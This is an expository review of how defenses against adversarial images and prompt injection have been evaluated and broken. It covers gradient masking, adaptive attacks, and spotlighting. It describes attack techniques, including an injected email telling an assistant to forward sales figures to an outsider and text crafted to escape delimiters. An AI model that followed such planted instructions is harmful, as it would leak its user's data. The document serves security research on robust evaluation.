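# Prompt injection defenses and the earlier history of broken adversarial-example defenses

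## Adversarial examples, prompt injection and adaptive attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs designed to make a trained model fail, and of defenses against them. The best-known of these inputs are adversarial examples, which are images or other inputs that an attacker alters, usually slightly, so that a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes) gets them wrong. In prompt injection, a newer attack, the attacker plants text in material that a language model will process, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer.

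Defenses against adversarial examples and prompt injection have a poor record. Between about 2016 and 2020, researchers broke one published image defense after another. Since 2025, they have been breaking defenses for language models too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They regard the new attacks as instances of the same problem and think the field forgot what it had learned from images. Whether those lessons apply to language models depends partly on details, because an altered photograph and a planted email differ in what the attacker may change and in what counts as success.

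### Adversarial examples

Take a classifier f, an image x and its true label y. An adversarial example is a second image x′ such that

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where D measures the distance between two images and ε is a small limit. A common choice for D is the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker make every value up to 8 steps brighter or darker. On a scale from 0 to 1 that is about 0.031, the limit that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, observed for most of the defenses they attacked (they write it as 8/256). To a person the two images look the same. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label.

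Because of the distance limit, nobody has to judge whether x′ still shows a cat. At so small a distance the true label presumably has not changed, so any other answer is an error. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that real attackers face no such limit. They defend the test by arguing that a model which fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. Passing the test, however, doesn't show that a model would withstand those attackers.

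To find x′, an attacker typically runs projected gradient descent, starting at x or a random point nearby. Each step computes the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to push the classifier further towards a mistake. The attack then moves every pixel slightly in that direction and brings any that are now more than ε from their original values back within that limit. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps per attack.

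### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

A language model continues the text it receives, so it has no fixed label to get wrong. An agent is software that runs such a model in a loop, lets it call tools (to search a mailbox or send a payment, for example) and feeds the results back to it as text. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) were the first to work out what happens when a stranger writes some of that text. They placed instructions in material that a model was likely to retrieve, and demonstrated the attack on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. They called it indirect prompt injection because the attacker never takes part in the conversation.

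The standard example of prompt injection involves an assistant with access to its user's email. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, imagines a stranger sending the user a message that instructs the assistant to look up the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. When the user asks for help with the morning's mail, the assistant reads the stranger's message and, if the attack works, follows its instructions.

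Prompt injection is possible because of how text reaches the model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how the software joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the output of every tool into one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Special marker tokens show where each part begins, but nothing in the architecture keeps the parts separate, and the model processes a stranger's sentence with the same machinery as its user's. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack that exploits programs that paste a visitor's input into a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the data separately, but a language model has no separate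 channel for data.

Jailbreaking is a different attack, though people often confuse the two. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and wants the model to produce something that its developer has forbidden. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, draws the line by asking who attacks: in a jailbreak it is the primary user of the system, and in an indirect prompt injection it is a third party, with the user often the victim. (The institute also recognizes a "direct" prompt injection, in which users override the developer's instructions with their own input. There too the user is the attacker.)

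The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters for detectors, the separate models or rules that flag inputs as attacks. A request for a napalm recipe looks bad whoever sends it, but a request to forward the sales figures is harmless if the user wrote it and an attack if a stranger did. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may block the napalm request and miss the stranger's. The wording alone may not show whether a text is an attack, so one has to know where it came from. Prompt injection also has no counterpart to ε, the limit on how much an adversarial example can change an input, because an attacker who can get an email into the mailbox can write more or less anything in it. Still, jailbreaks and prompt injection share techniques, and researchers often study them together. The twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke include some against each.

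### What the attacker knows and may do

A claim that a defense works needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources they may use. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, the claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Critics must also stay within the threat model when they try to refute the claim. If a paper claims that an image defense is robust up to a distance of 1.5, someone who fools the model at a distance of 3 has learned something useful about the model but has not broken the defense.

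For agents, Hofer and colleagues use a typical threat model. The attacker can write to some of the content the agent will read, but cannot change the user's request or the system prompt. The attacker tries to make the agent take a specific action, such as sending a certain email, and a program then checks whether it did. In the easier variant, the attacker knows exactly which task the user will set, while in the harder one, the attacker knows only the general kind of task and needs a single injection that works across many such tasks.

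The threat model also specifies the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's weights and can compute gradients, which projected gradient descent requires. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who see the model's probabilities for each possible output from those who see only the finished text. The latter have a harder task because a near miss looks much like a complete failure. Black-box attackers also depend on their query budget, the number of inputs they may submit to the defended system.

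Defenders still cannot count on secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and security researchers have held to Kerckhoffs's principle since. In machine learning, the principle means assuming that the attacker knows which defense is in place and how it works. An attacker can know this and still have only black-box access to the model. When Hofer and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-5, they assumed full knowledge of the agent's design, including its prompt templates and tool-call format, but no access to the model's weights.

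A defender may still keep a secret, like a cipher's key. Carlini and colleagues require that the secret be easy to replace if it leaks and that an attacker be unable to work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input meet both requirements, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because anyone can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

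Even a secret that meets both conditions may not help. An early idea for defending against prompt injection was to enclose untrusted text between delimiters, and a developer could generate new, unguessable ones each time. Willison showed in 2023 that an attacker could succeed without guessing them, by writing text inside the delimiters that made the original task look finished and then gave a new instruction.

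The last part of a threat model is how much computing power the attacker has. Nasr and colleagues assume a great deal, because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. In their view, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is far less secure than a cipher. This standard is fair for a claim of robustness but harsh for a company that would be content to make attacks require a lot of computation. They leave attacks that use less computing power to later work.

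### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test runs a defense against a fixed set of attacks that were assembled without that defense in mind. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against a particular defense after that defense is final. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but they tend to overstate how well a defense works. Existing attacks were developed against earlier models and defenses, so they may fail against a new defense only because they weren't designed for it.

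Gradient masking is the classic way a defense can appear stronger than it is. Some defenses make the model's gradients useless to projected gradient descent, so the attack fails to find adversarial images. Those images still exist, as Carlini and colleagues explain, and an attacker who understands the defense can find them by using a different loss function (the quantity the search tries to increase) or by querying the model as a black box.

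Agent evaluations show a similar pattern. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found it much more robust than its predecessor against the hijacking attacks from earlier evaluations. Its staff then organized an exercise to develop attacks specifically for the upgraded model, and the success rate rose dramatically. Testing only the old attacks would have shown an improvement without revealing most of the remaining weakness.

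Whether an attack counts as adaptive is partly a matter of degree. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that authors often tested their own defense with an attack adapted to break an earlier one, without rethinking it. They conclude that adapting an attack cannot be automated, because a person has to study the defense, guess which component it depends on and target that component. This is one reason to separate self-tests, the evaluations that a defense's own authors report, from re-tests, in which someone attacks a published defense anew. In a self-test, authors have to try in earnest to break their own defense, and Carlini and colleagues consider it very easy to fool oneself when doing so.

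All this reflects an asymmetry between breaking a defense and proving that it works. Athalye and colleagues observe that a single way around a defense is enough to show that it fails, while its defender has to show that no attack can succeed. No finite number of failed attacks shows that. Random testing provides even weaker evidence. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1 percent chance of hitting a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find one in minutes. A successful attack within the threat model is therefore conclusive, while the evidence from a failed one depends on the skill and effort behind it. A mathematical proof would avoid this problem, but only for the exact property it covers.

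### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Papers on adversarial images often report accuracy under attack instead, which falls as the success rate rises. Either number can be misleading, depending on how evaluators combine results from different attacks and how many attempts they allow the attacker.

Suppose that a classifier labels 100 test images correctly, and that a researcher runs three attacks on them. Each attack breaks ten images, and no image falls to more than one attack. The best single attack has a success rate of 10 percent, and a paper that reports it will give the accuracy under attack as 90 percent. But thirty of the images have a known adversarial example. Counting the worst case for each input gives a success rate of 30 percent and an accuracy of 70. In symbols, let s(a, x) be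 1 if the classifier is still right about image x after attack a, and 0 if it is not. Then

min over a of [mean over x of s(a, x)] = 0.90, while
mean over x of [min over a of s(a, x)] = 0.70.

Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-input version because an attacker can choose a different method for each image. The two figures are equal only if one attack breaks every image that any other attack breaks.

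The per-input figure assumes that the attacker can find out which method works. An attacker with white-box access can do this without touching the defended system, by rehearsing on a private copy of the model and then using only the version that succeeded. A black-box attacker may have to query the defended system to find out, and someone who can send only one email cannot collect all thirty.

The number of attempts matters at least as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Against a defense that stops 99 percent of attempts, the attacker's chance of success is about 10 percent after 10 attempts, 50 percent after 69, 63 percent after 100, and 95 percent after 300. Willison writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade", and these figures support that view when an attacker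 can keep trying.

Real attempts are not independent, however, because some tasks are much harder to hijack than others. Language models' output is partly random, so the same injection can fail once and work the next time. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) raised its average success rate from 57 to 80 percent by repeating its attacks. Two independent attempts at 57 percent would already have given about 82 percent, so some tasks must have withstood repeated attacks.

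Hofer and colleagues saw both effects on GPT-5. They had a language model write and refine injections for 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. They ran the optimization four times and tried each resulting injection six times, for 24 trials per pair. Injections optimized to work across many tasks succeeded in only 4.7 percent of trials, but they succeeded at least once on 30.0 percent of the pairs. If the trials had been independent and the pairs equally vulnerable, that success rate would have broken about two thirds of the pairs. Injections tailored to a single task succeeded in almost as many trials, 4.5 percent, but their successes were concentrated on only about 14 percent of the pairs.

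The number of attempts a real attacker gets depends on the system, but a hundred is not many. In a public competition that NIST helped analyze, just over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, or around 600 attempts per person.

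## Re-tests of image defenses, 2016 to 2020

Four re-tests between 2016 and 2020 did much to shape how researchers evaluate image defenses. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all four and David Wagner co-wrote three. This overlap is less of a concern for successful attacks than it would be for claims that a defense works, because anyone with the classifier and the altered image can check that the label is wrong.

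### Defensive distillation

To classify an image, a neural network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Distillation began as a way to copy a large network into a smaller one. The small network learns from the large one's probabilities instead of from plain labels, so a handwritten 7 might come with the label "80 percent seven, 20 percent one". Nicolas Papernot and colleagues turned the method into a defense. Their two networks have the same size, and during training both divide the logits z by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax:

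pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

After the second network is trained, the defender sets T back to 1. The argument was that the softer labels would keep this network from overfitting its training images, and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lie.

The defense looked strong in its first tests. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, an existing attack succeeded 91 percent of the time at T = 1, 24 percent at T = 5 and 0.5 percent at T = 100. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step along the gradient.

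Their report is from July 2016. That month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defense on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* by modifying a standard attack. They shrank the logits before the softmax and made two other minor changes. The modified attack produced the label they wanted on 96.4 percent of images and altered an average of 4.7 percent of the pixels.

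Carlini and Wagner explained why the older attacks had failed in a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). A network trained with its logits divided by a temperature T of 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When T is set back to 1, the softmax gives the top class a probability of practically one and the other classes probabilities so small that 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds them to zero. The gradient then rounds to zero as well, so attacks that rely on it fail. This was a case of gradient masking, apparently an unintentional one.

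The new attack works on the logits, which do not saturate in this way. For a target class t, it searches for an image x′ that minimizes the squared distance to the original plus a constant times

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ),

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i. The inner difference is positive as long as some other class beats t, and κ sets the margin by which t has to win. The attack succeeded on every image against distilled networks, both on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Here distance means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Distillation raised the average distance that the attack needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner say that distillation added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled, but it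 doubled from one invisible amount to another.

They also repeated the temperature experiment. The old attack again succeeded less often as T rose, but temperature had no effect on the distance the new attack needed (correlation −0.05). So the original experiment had measured how well temperature disables one kind of attack, and its trend had made the defense look more convincing than it was.

Another attack avoided using the distilled network's gradients. Adversarial examples often transfer: an image made to fool one model also fools another. Carlini and Wagner made examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence and tested them on the distilled network. At a confidence setting of κ = 40, all of them fooled it. Between two ordinary networks κ = 20 was enough, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder. Dividing the logits by T should also restore the gradients for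 the fast gradient sign method, but distillation still stopped that attack, and Carlini and Wagner write that they do not know why.

### Ten detectors

Attempts to classify adversarial images correctly kept failing, so researchers tried to detect and reject them instead, which seemed easier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from the first seven papers on this approach. Some detectors used a second neural network trained to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Others looked for statistical differences between the two, or checked whether the classifier's prediction stayed the same after blurring the image or randomly changing the network.

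They tested each detector against up to three attackers. One did not know the detector existed. Another knew everything about it, including its weights. The last knew the method but not the trained detector, so it had to train a substitute on separate data.

Even the attacker who knew nothing about the detectors showed that six of the ten were much weaker than their designers believed. One detector, which examined a network's inner layers, caught 99 percent of the images produced by simple attacks. Against the stronger attack from 2016, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 percent and wrongly flagged 28 percent of clean images. Many of the original tests had relied on the fast gradient sign method, which its inventors meant to illustrate a theory about neural networks, not to test defenses seriously.

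Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel tried to detect adversarial images with principal component analysis, which re-expresses images as combinations of patterns ordered by how much they vary across the data. Adversarial digits contained unusually large amounts of the patterns that vary least. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this difference and traced it to the border of the images. Almost every MNIST digit has an empty border where pixels are almost always zero, and the attacks had added faint noise there. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no difference. The detector worked because of the layout of one dataset, and an attacker could probably evade it by leaving the border unchanged.

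An attacker who knows the detector has to fool two systems at once. Carlini and Wagner did this by merging them into one. Suppose the classifier F has N classes and the detector D outputs a score Z_D(x) that is positive when it flags the image. They added an (N+1)th class, "adversarial", and gave it the logit

(Z_D(x) + 1) · max over j of Z_F(x)ⱼ.

The new class's logit exceeds every other logit exactly when the detector flags the image (assuming, as is normal, that the largest of the other logits is positive). The attacker can run an ordinary targeted attack on the merged classifier, aimed at any class except the new one. On MNIST, one of the detectors had caught 98 percent of the images from an attacker unaware of it. It caught none from the merged attack, and the average distance needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

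The hardest detector to beat ran the network 30 times, each time with a different random set of neurons switched off, and flagged images on which the runs disagreed. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95 percent of images from an attacker unaware of the detector and still caught 60 percent from the merged attack. Carlini and Wagner traced the merged attack's failure to their own formula, which mixed quantities of very different sizes and so guided the search poorly. They instead searched for an image that the network would assign to the target class under many different random sets of switched-off neurons, which raised the attack's success rate to 98 percent. The changes had to be about five times larger than on an unprotected CIFAR-10 network, but were still too small to see. On MNIST, they were nearly visible. This is the only one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner call "not completely broken".

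On CIFAR-10, the attacker could evade every detector without visibly changing the images, and detectors built from a second neural network did worst. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors, whose code had not been shared, and they found the inner-layer detector very hard to train. A better-trained copy might have caught more than 81 percent of the images from an attacker unaware of the detector. It is much less likely to have withstood the merged attack, which succeeded against detectors of several different designs.

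### Nine defenses and three kinds of obfuscated gradients

By 2018, researchers commonly tested their defenses against attacks that take many gradient steps, and new defenses appeared to survive them. Athalye and colleagues examined the papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They included all nine defenses that claimed to withstand white-box attackers without offering a mathematical proof, so they did not pick out the weak ones.

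"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) reports that seven of the nine defenses it examined relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by the design of the defense. (A network can also come to mask its gradients during training without anyone planning it.) Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within each paper's threat model. They describe three ways a defense can obscure the gradient and a way for an attacker to get around each.

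Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step of the computation is not smooth. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative of the encoding is usually zero. Software computes a gradient by running the image forward through the network, then working backward from the output to the pixels and multiplying the derivatives of the steps. If one step has no useful derivative, the resulting gradient is not useful either.

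The remedy is to use the real step on the way forward and a smooth substitute on the way back. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation. Many defenses clean up the image with some function g before passing it to the classifier f. Since g(x) is close to x, the function that changes nothing can serve as the substitute, and

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂).

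The attacker cleans the image, computes the ordinary classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies that gradient to the original. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. The forward pass has to use the real cleaning function. Attacks that used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes worked far less well or not at all.

To attack thermometer encoding, the re-test replaced each jump in the encoding with a ramp. This reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, whereas the original paper's own attack had left it at 50 percent. A version that also used adversarial training (training on attacked images) fell from 80 percent to 30, below what adversarial training achieves alone. The original paper already contained a sign that its white-box attack was weak. An attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who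 cannot, but the white-box attack left this version at 80 percent accuracy, while examples transferred from another model cut it to 67 percent.

Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices when they classify an image. One of the nine resized each image by a random amount and padded it at random. A gradient computed for one such choice is of little use for the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation, is to attack the average over the random choices t, which the attacker can do because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

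∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))].

At each step, the attacker estimates the average gradient over the defense's random choices from a sample of them. Ten samples per step were enough against a defense that switched off neurons at random. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization," which proposed the resizing defense, considered an attack over many more random choices than it tested but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The strongest attack in that paper left the classifier with 32.8 percent accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero, and they counted an image as broken only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten.

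Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a long loop of computation before it classifies. Defense-GAN, for example, uses a neural network that generates images of digits. It searches for the generated image closest to the input and classifies that image instead. Computing the gradient backward through hundreds of search steps involves multiplying many factors, and the product tends to shrink toward zero or grow out of control. The attacker can avoid this with a change of variables, writing the image as x = h(z) and choosing h so that the defense's clean-up step g leaves its outputs unchanged, i.e. g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then searches over z, and the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

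With Defense-GAN, h is the image generator. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits among the images it can generate, only 1.46 times as far from the originals as is needed to fool an unprotected classifier. This defeats the defense in principle but not as implemented, because Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and shifts even images it should leave unchanged, which disrupts the attack. Against the implementation, they had to use a substitute in the backward pass and succeeded on only 45 percent of images. They also used a backward-pass substitute against PixelDefend, a similar defense, and reduced its accuracy from the reported 46 percent to 9 percent.

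The table gives each defense's accuracy under attack. The figures for thermometer encoding, the input transformations and PixelDefend are for the versions without adversarial training. Limits of 0.031 and 0.015 apply to the largest change in any pixel value, and a limit of 0.005 applies to the root-mean-square change over the whole image. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

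| Defense | Kind of obfuscated gradient | Test images | Limit | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations (e.g. JPEG compression) | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5% |
| Random switching-off of neurons | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
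| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training by Madry and colleagues | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because ImageNet is much harder to defend than CIFAR-10 and MNIST is much easier. Defense-GAN's 55 percent on MNIST is therefore less impressive than it looks. The detector in the table was intended only for studying adversarial examples, not as a defense. Images made to fool the classifier with high confidence, without taking the detector into account, passed as clean 97 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for real clean images.

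The defense that held came from Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, who trained their network on adversarial examples generated with projected gradient descent. Athalye and colleagues could not push its accuracy below the claimed level. Ordinary attacks succeed against it about half the time, which is reassuring because it suggests that the gradients are sound and the search is working. Mądry and colleagues had also already run all the checks that expose masked gradients. Still, the defense did not solve the problem. The network gets 47 percent of images right under attack, while an unprotected network of the same period gets 95 percent of unaltered images right. Other researchers had found adversarial training hard to scale to ImageNet, and a network trained against small changes to every pixel gains only limited protection under other measures of distance.

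The claim for cascade adversarial training, a variant of adversarial training, also held up, but it was modest. The defense's developers had run a strong attack on it and reported 16 percent accuracy.

### Thirteen defenses whose authors had tried adaptive attacks

These criticisms led more authors to test their defenses with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defenses tested this way at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences, looking for a variety of ideas, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one without needing new techniques. Twelve of the thirteen groups of authors replied and confirmed that the attacks worked. The interesting question is therefore why the defenders' own sincere attempts at adaptive attacks had failed.

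"The Odds are Odd", one of the thirteen, proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and compares the logits with and without the noise, on the assumption that noise shifts the logits of an adversarial image much more than those of a clean one. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the detector's alarm score as a sum of two terms. The first is large when noise often changes the predicted class, and the second is large when the classifier is unusually confident without noise. An adversarial image escapes detection only if the sum is small.

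The paper that proposed the detector had tested it against an adaptive attack that averaged over the noise, which keeps the first term low. But the attack still used the usual objective of projected gradient descent, which maximizes the classifier's confidence in the wrong class, so the detector could identify the image from the second term. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a clean image from another class and altered their own image until its logits matched. The detector caught 17 percent of these altered images, compared with the 71.4 percent detection rate claimed in the paper. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none, even though it flags some clean images by mistake.

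ME-Net deletes a large share of an image's pixels at random, reconstructs the image from the rest and classifies the reconstruction. Researchers had already broken several defenses that used a similar random clean-up step. The ME-Net paper used the backward-pass substitute to get past the reconstruction when testing the defense, and repeated the attack from several random starting points. Within each attack, however, it computed every gradient for a single random choice of pixels.

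Repeating the attack on ME-Net does not help, because each run still follows unreliable gradients. Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the original result, with accuracies of 35 percent for plain ME-Net and 50 percent for ME-Net with adversarial training. When they averaged every gradient over 40 random choices, the accuracies fell to 15 and 32 percent. A network of the same design with adversarial training but no ME-Net keeps more than 40 percent, so adding ME-Net made that network easier to attack, probably because its training used the weaker attack. ME-Net did have some real benefit, since attacks on the underlying network without the reconstruction step could not push its accuracy below 10 percent, although it had never trained on adversarial examples.

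Tramèr et al. (2020) expected a defense called asymmetrical adversarial training to withstand their attacks, writing that its developers "seemed to have done everything right". The defense has one detector for each class, trained on adversarial examples. A classifier assigns the image to a class, and then that class's detector accepts or rejects it. The developers had tested the defense with an adaptive attack that first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the detectors except the true class's. But only the predicted class's detector determines whether the image is accepted. If the classifier now labels a cat as a dog, raising the truck detector's score doesn't help the attacker, and it uses up part of the small change that the attacker may make to the image.

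The better attack fixes a target class in advance, makes the classifier predict that class, raises only that class's detector score, and repeats the process for each of the other wrong classes. With the detectors set to reject 5 percent of clean images, accuracy fell from 30 percent to 11. The accuracy of a second version of the defense, which classifies with the detectors alone, fell from 55 percent to 37. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove a stronger attack is impossible, but doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times lowered the accuracy by only one more point.

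The flaw was different in each of these three cases, and they say that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. This is the main ground for their claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They also argue informally that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. They also point to AutoAttack, an automatic set of attacks from the same year, which had been run on four of the same defenses and only partly broke two that hand-designed attacks broke completely.

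The argument shows that no fixed attack, or fixed list of attacks, is a sufficient test. Tramèr and colleagues also say that no automated tool, "no matter how sophisticated", could evaluate a defense comprehensively, but their evidence doesn't establish that. A program that could read a defense, guess which part it depends on and write a new attack would not be a fixed attack. In 2020 only people could do this, and the resulting advice not to reuse an old adaptive attack as a template was sound.

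### The lessons researchers wrote down

Athalye and colleagues published five warning signs of masked gradients in 2018. A year later Carlini and colleagues published a much longer checklist, and they write that they included each item because they knew of several failed evaluations in which it would have exposed the flaw. The main points of both, with some evidence from the re-tests, are these:

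1. State a precise threat model, and assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. A test against an attacker who is unaware of the defense is a bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner came to regret that their 2017 study had not said so, because others cited it to justify testing only that attacker.

2. Attack the complete, final defense with attacks designed for it. A detector and the classifier behind it count as one system, and any change to the defense calls for a new attack.

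3. Start from strong attacks that take many steps, and make the attacks truly different from one another. Several near-copies of the same gradient attack add little. An attack that the defender used in training is a poor test, because the network may have adapted to it in particular.

4. Include attacks that do not use the defended model's gradients. The tester can query the model as a black box, or make adversarial examples on a similar undefended model and see whether they transfer.

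5. Deal with randomness and with steps that have no useful gradient. One defense, k-Winners Take All, made its gradients useless on purpose. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the image and cut its accuracy from 50 percent to 0.16.

6. Run every attack until more effort stops helping. Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. In one of the thirteen defenses, a group of networks that vote together, merely tripling the size of each step reduced accuracy from 48 percent to 26.

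7. Check for the five warning signs of masked gradients. They are that single-step attacks beat attacks with many steps, that black-box attacks beat white-box ones, that an attacker with no limit on the change still fails on some images, that random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not, and that a larger limit does not increase success.

8. Report what the defense costs when nobody is attacking. For a classifier this means its accuracy on clean inputs. For a detector it means the share of clean inputs that it flags, together with the share of attacks that it catches.

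9. Report the worst case for each input, not just the best single attack.

10. Test the parts of a defense separately, and compare the whole with simpler alternatives. Thermometer encoding and ME-Net both looked useful until someone compared them with adversarial training alone.

11. Publish the code and the trained model. Carlini and colleagues note that the 2018 re-test spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as attacking them.

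12. Do not treat a clean checklist as proof of robustness.

Carlini and colleagues say in the checklist itself that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that useless defenses could satisfy all of them, and note that some of the strongest defenses of the time, including the one by Mądry and colleagues, did not. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) likewise describes later automatic indicators as only hints that an evaluation has failed.

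In their 2020 re-test, Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the original evaluation of the noise-based detector, yet it caught none of their final attacks. Another defense combined several networks using an error-correcting code. Its developers had checked for masked gradients but misread the result. They argued that the gradients were sound because accuracy fell towards zero as the limit on pixel changes grew. But accuracy was still nearly 40 percent at a limit of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image into the same uniform gray. Numerical errors were making the gradients unreliable. After Tramèr and colleagues fixed the source of these errors and strengthened the attack, accuracy at a limit of 0.031 fell from 57 percent to under 5 percent.

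The warning signs reveal a search that is going badly, but they do not reliably catch an attack with the wrong objective. The adaptive attack on asymmetrical adversarial training had fine gradients, but it maximized a quantity that did not correspond to fooling the defense. Such an attack can fail even if its search finds the best possible answer.

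## How prompt injection defenses were first tested, 2023 to 2025

Some of the researchers who had broken image defenses later worked on prompt injection. David Wagner helped build three well-known trained defenses, and Florian Tramèr helped build AgentDojo, a widely used test bed for hijacking agents. The field did apply some of its earlier lessons, so Nasr and colleagues oversimplify a little when they say it overlooked them. Several papers assumed an attacker who knew the defense, and a few ran gradient attacks on the finished model. But many of the lowest attack success rates came from tests that did not adapt the attack to the defense.

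### Spotlighting

Spotlighting is a way of writing prompts so that untrusted text looks different from the rest of the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. With delimiting, the software puts a special symbol before and after the untrusted document, and the system prompt tells the model never to obey instructions between the symbols. With datamarking, the software replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so the whole text is marked. With encoding, it converts the document to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and the model has to decode it while doing its task.

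To test these ideas, they generated 1,000 documents containing variations on one simple attack, which told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. The attack counted as successful only if the keyword replaced the answer, not if a summary only mentioned it in passing. They tested three OpenAI models to which they had black-box access.

On GPT-3.5 Turbo the attack succeeded around 60 percent of the time, and a plain warning in the system prompt hardly helped. Delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking cut it to 3.1 percent when the model summarized documents and 8 percent when it answered questions about them, and encoding cut it to 0 and 1.8 percent, respectively. On this model, only encoding matched the paper's headline result, a fall from over 50 percent to below 2. But GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes in decoding, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for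 stronger models such as GPT-4. Datamarking did not reduce performance on four standard language benchmarks.

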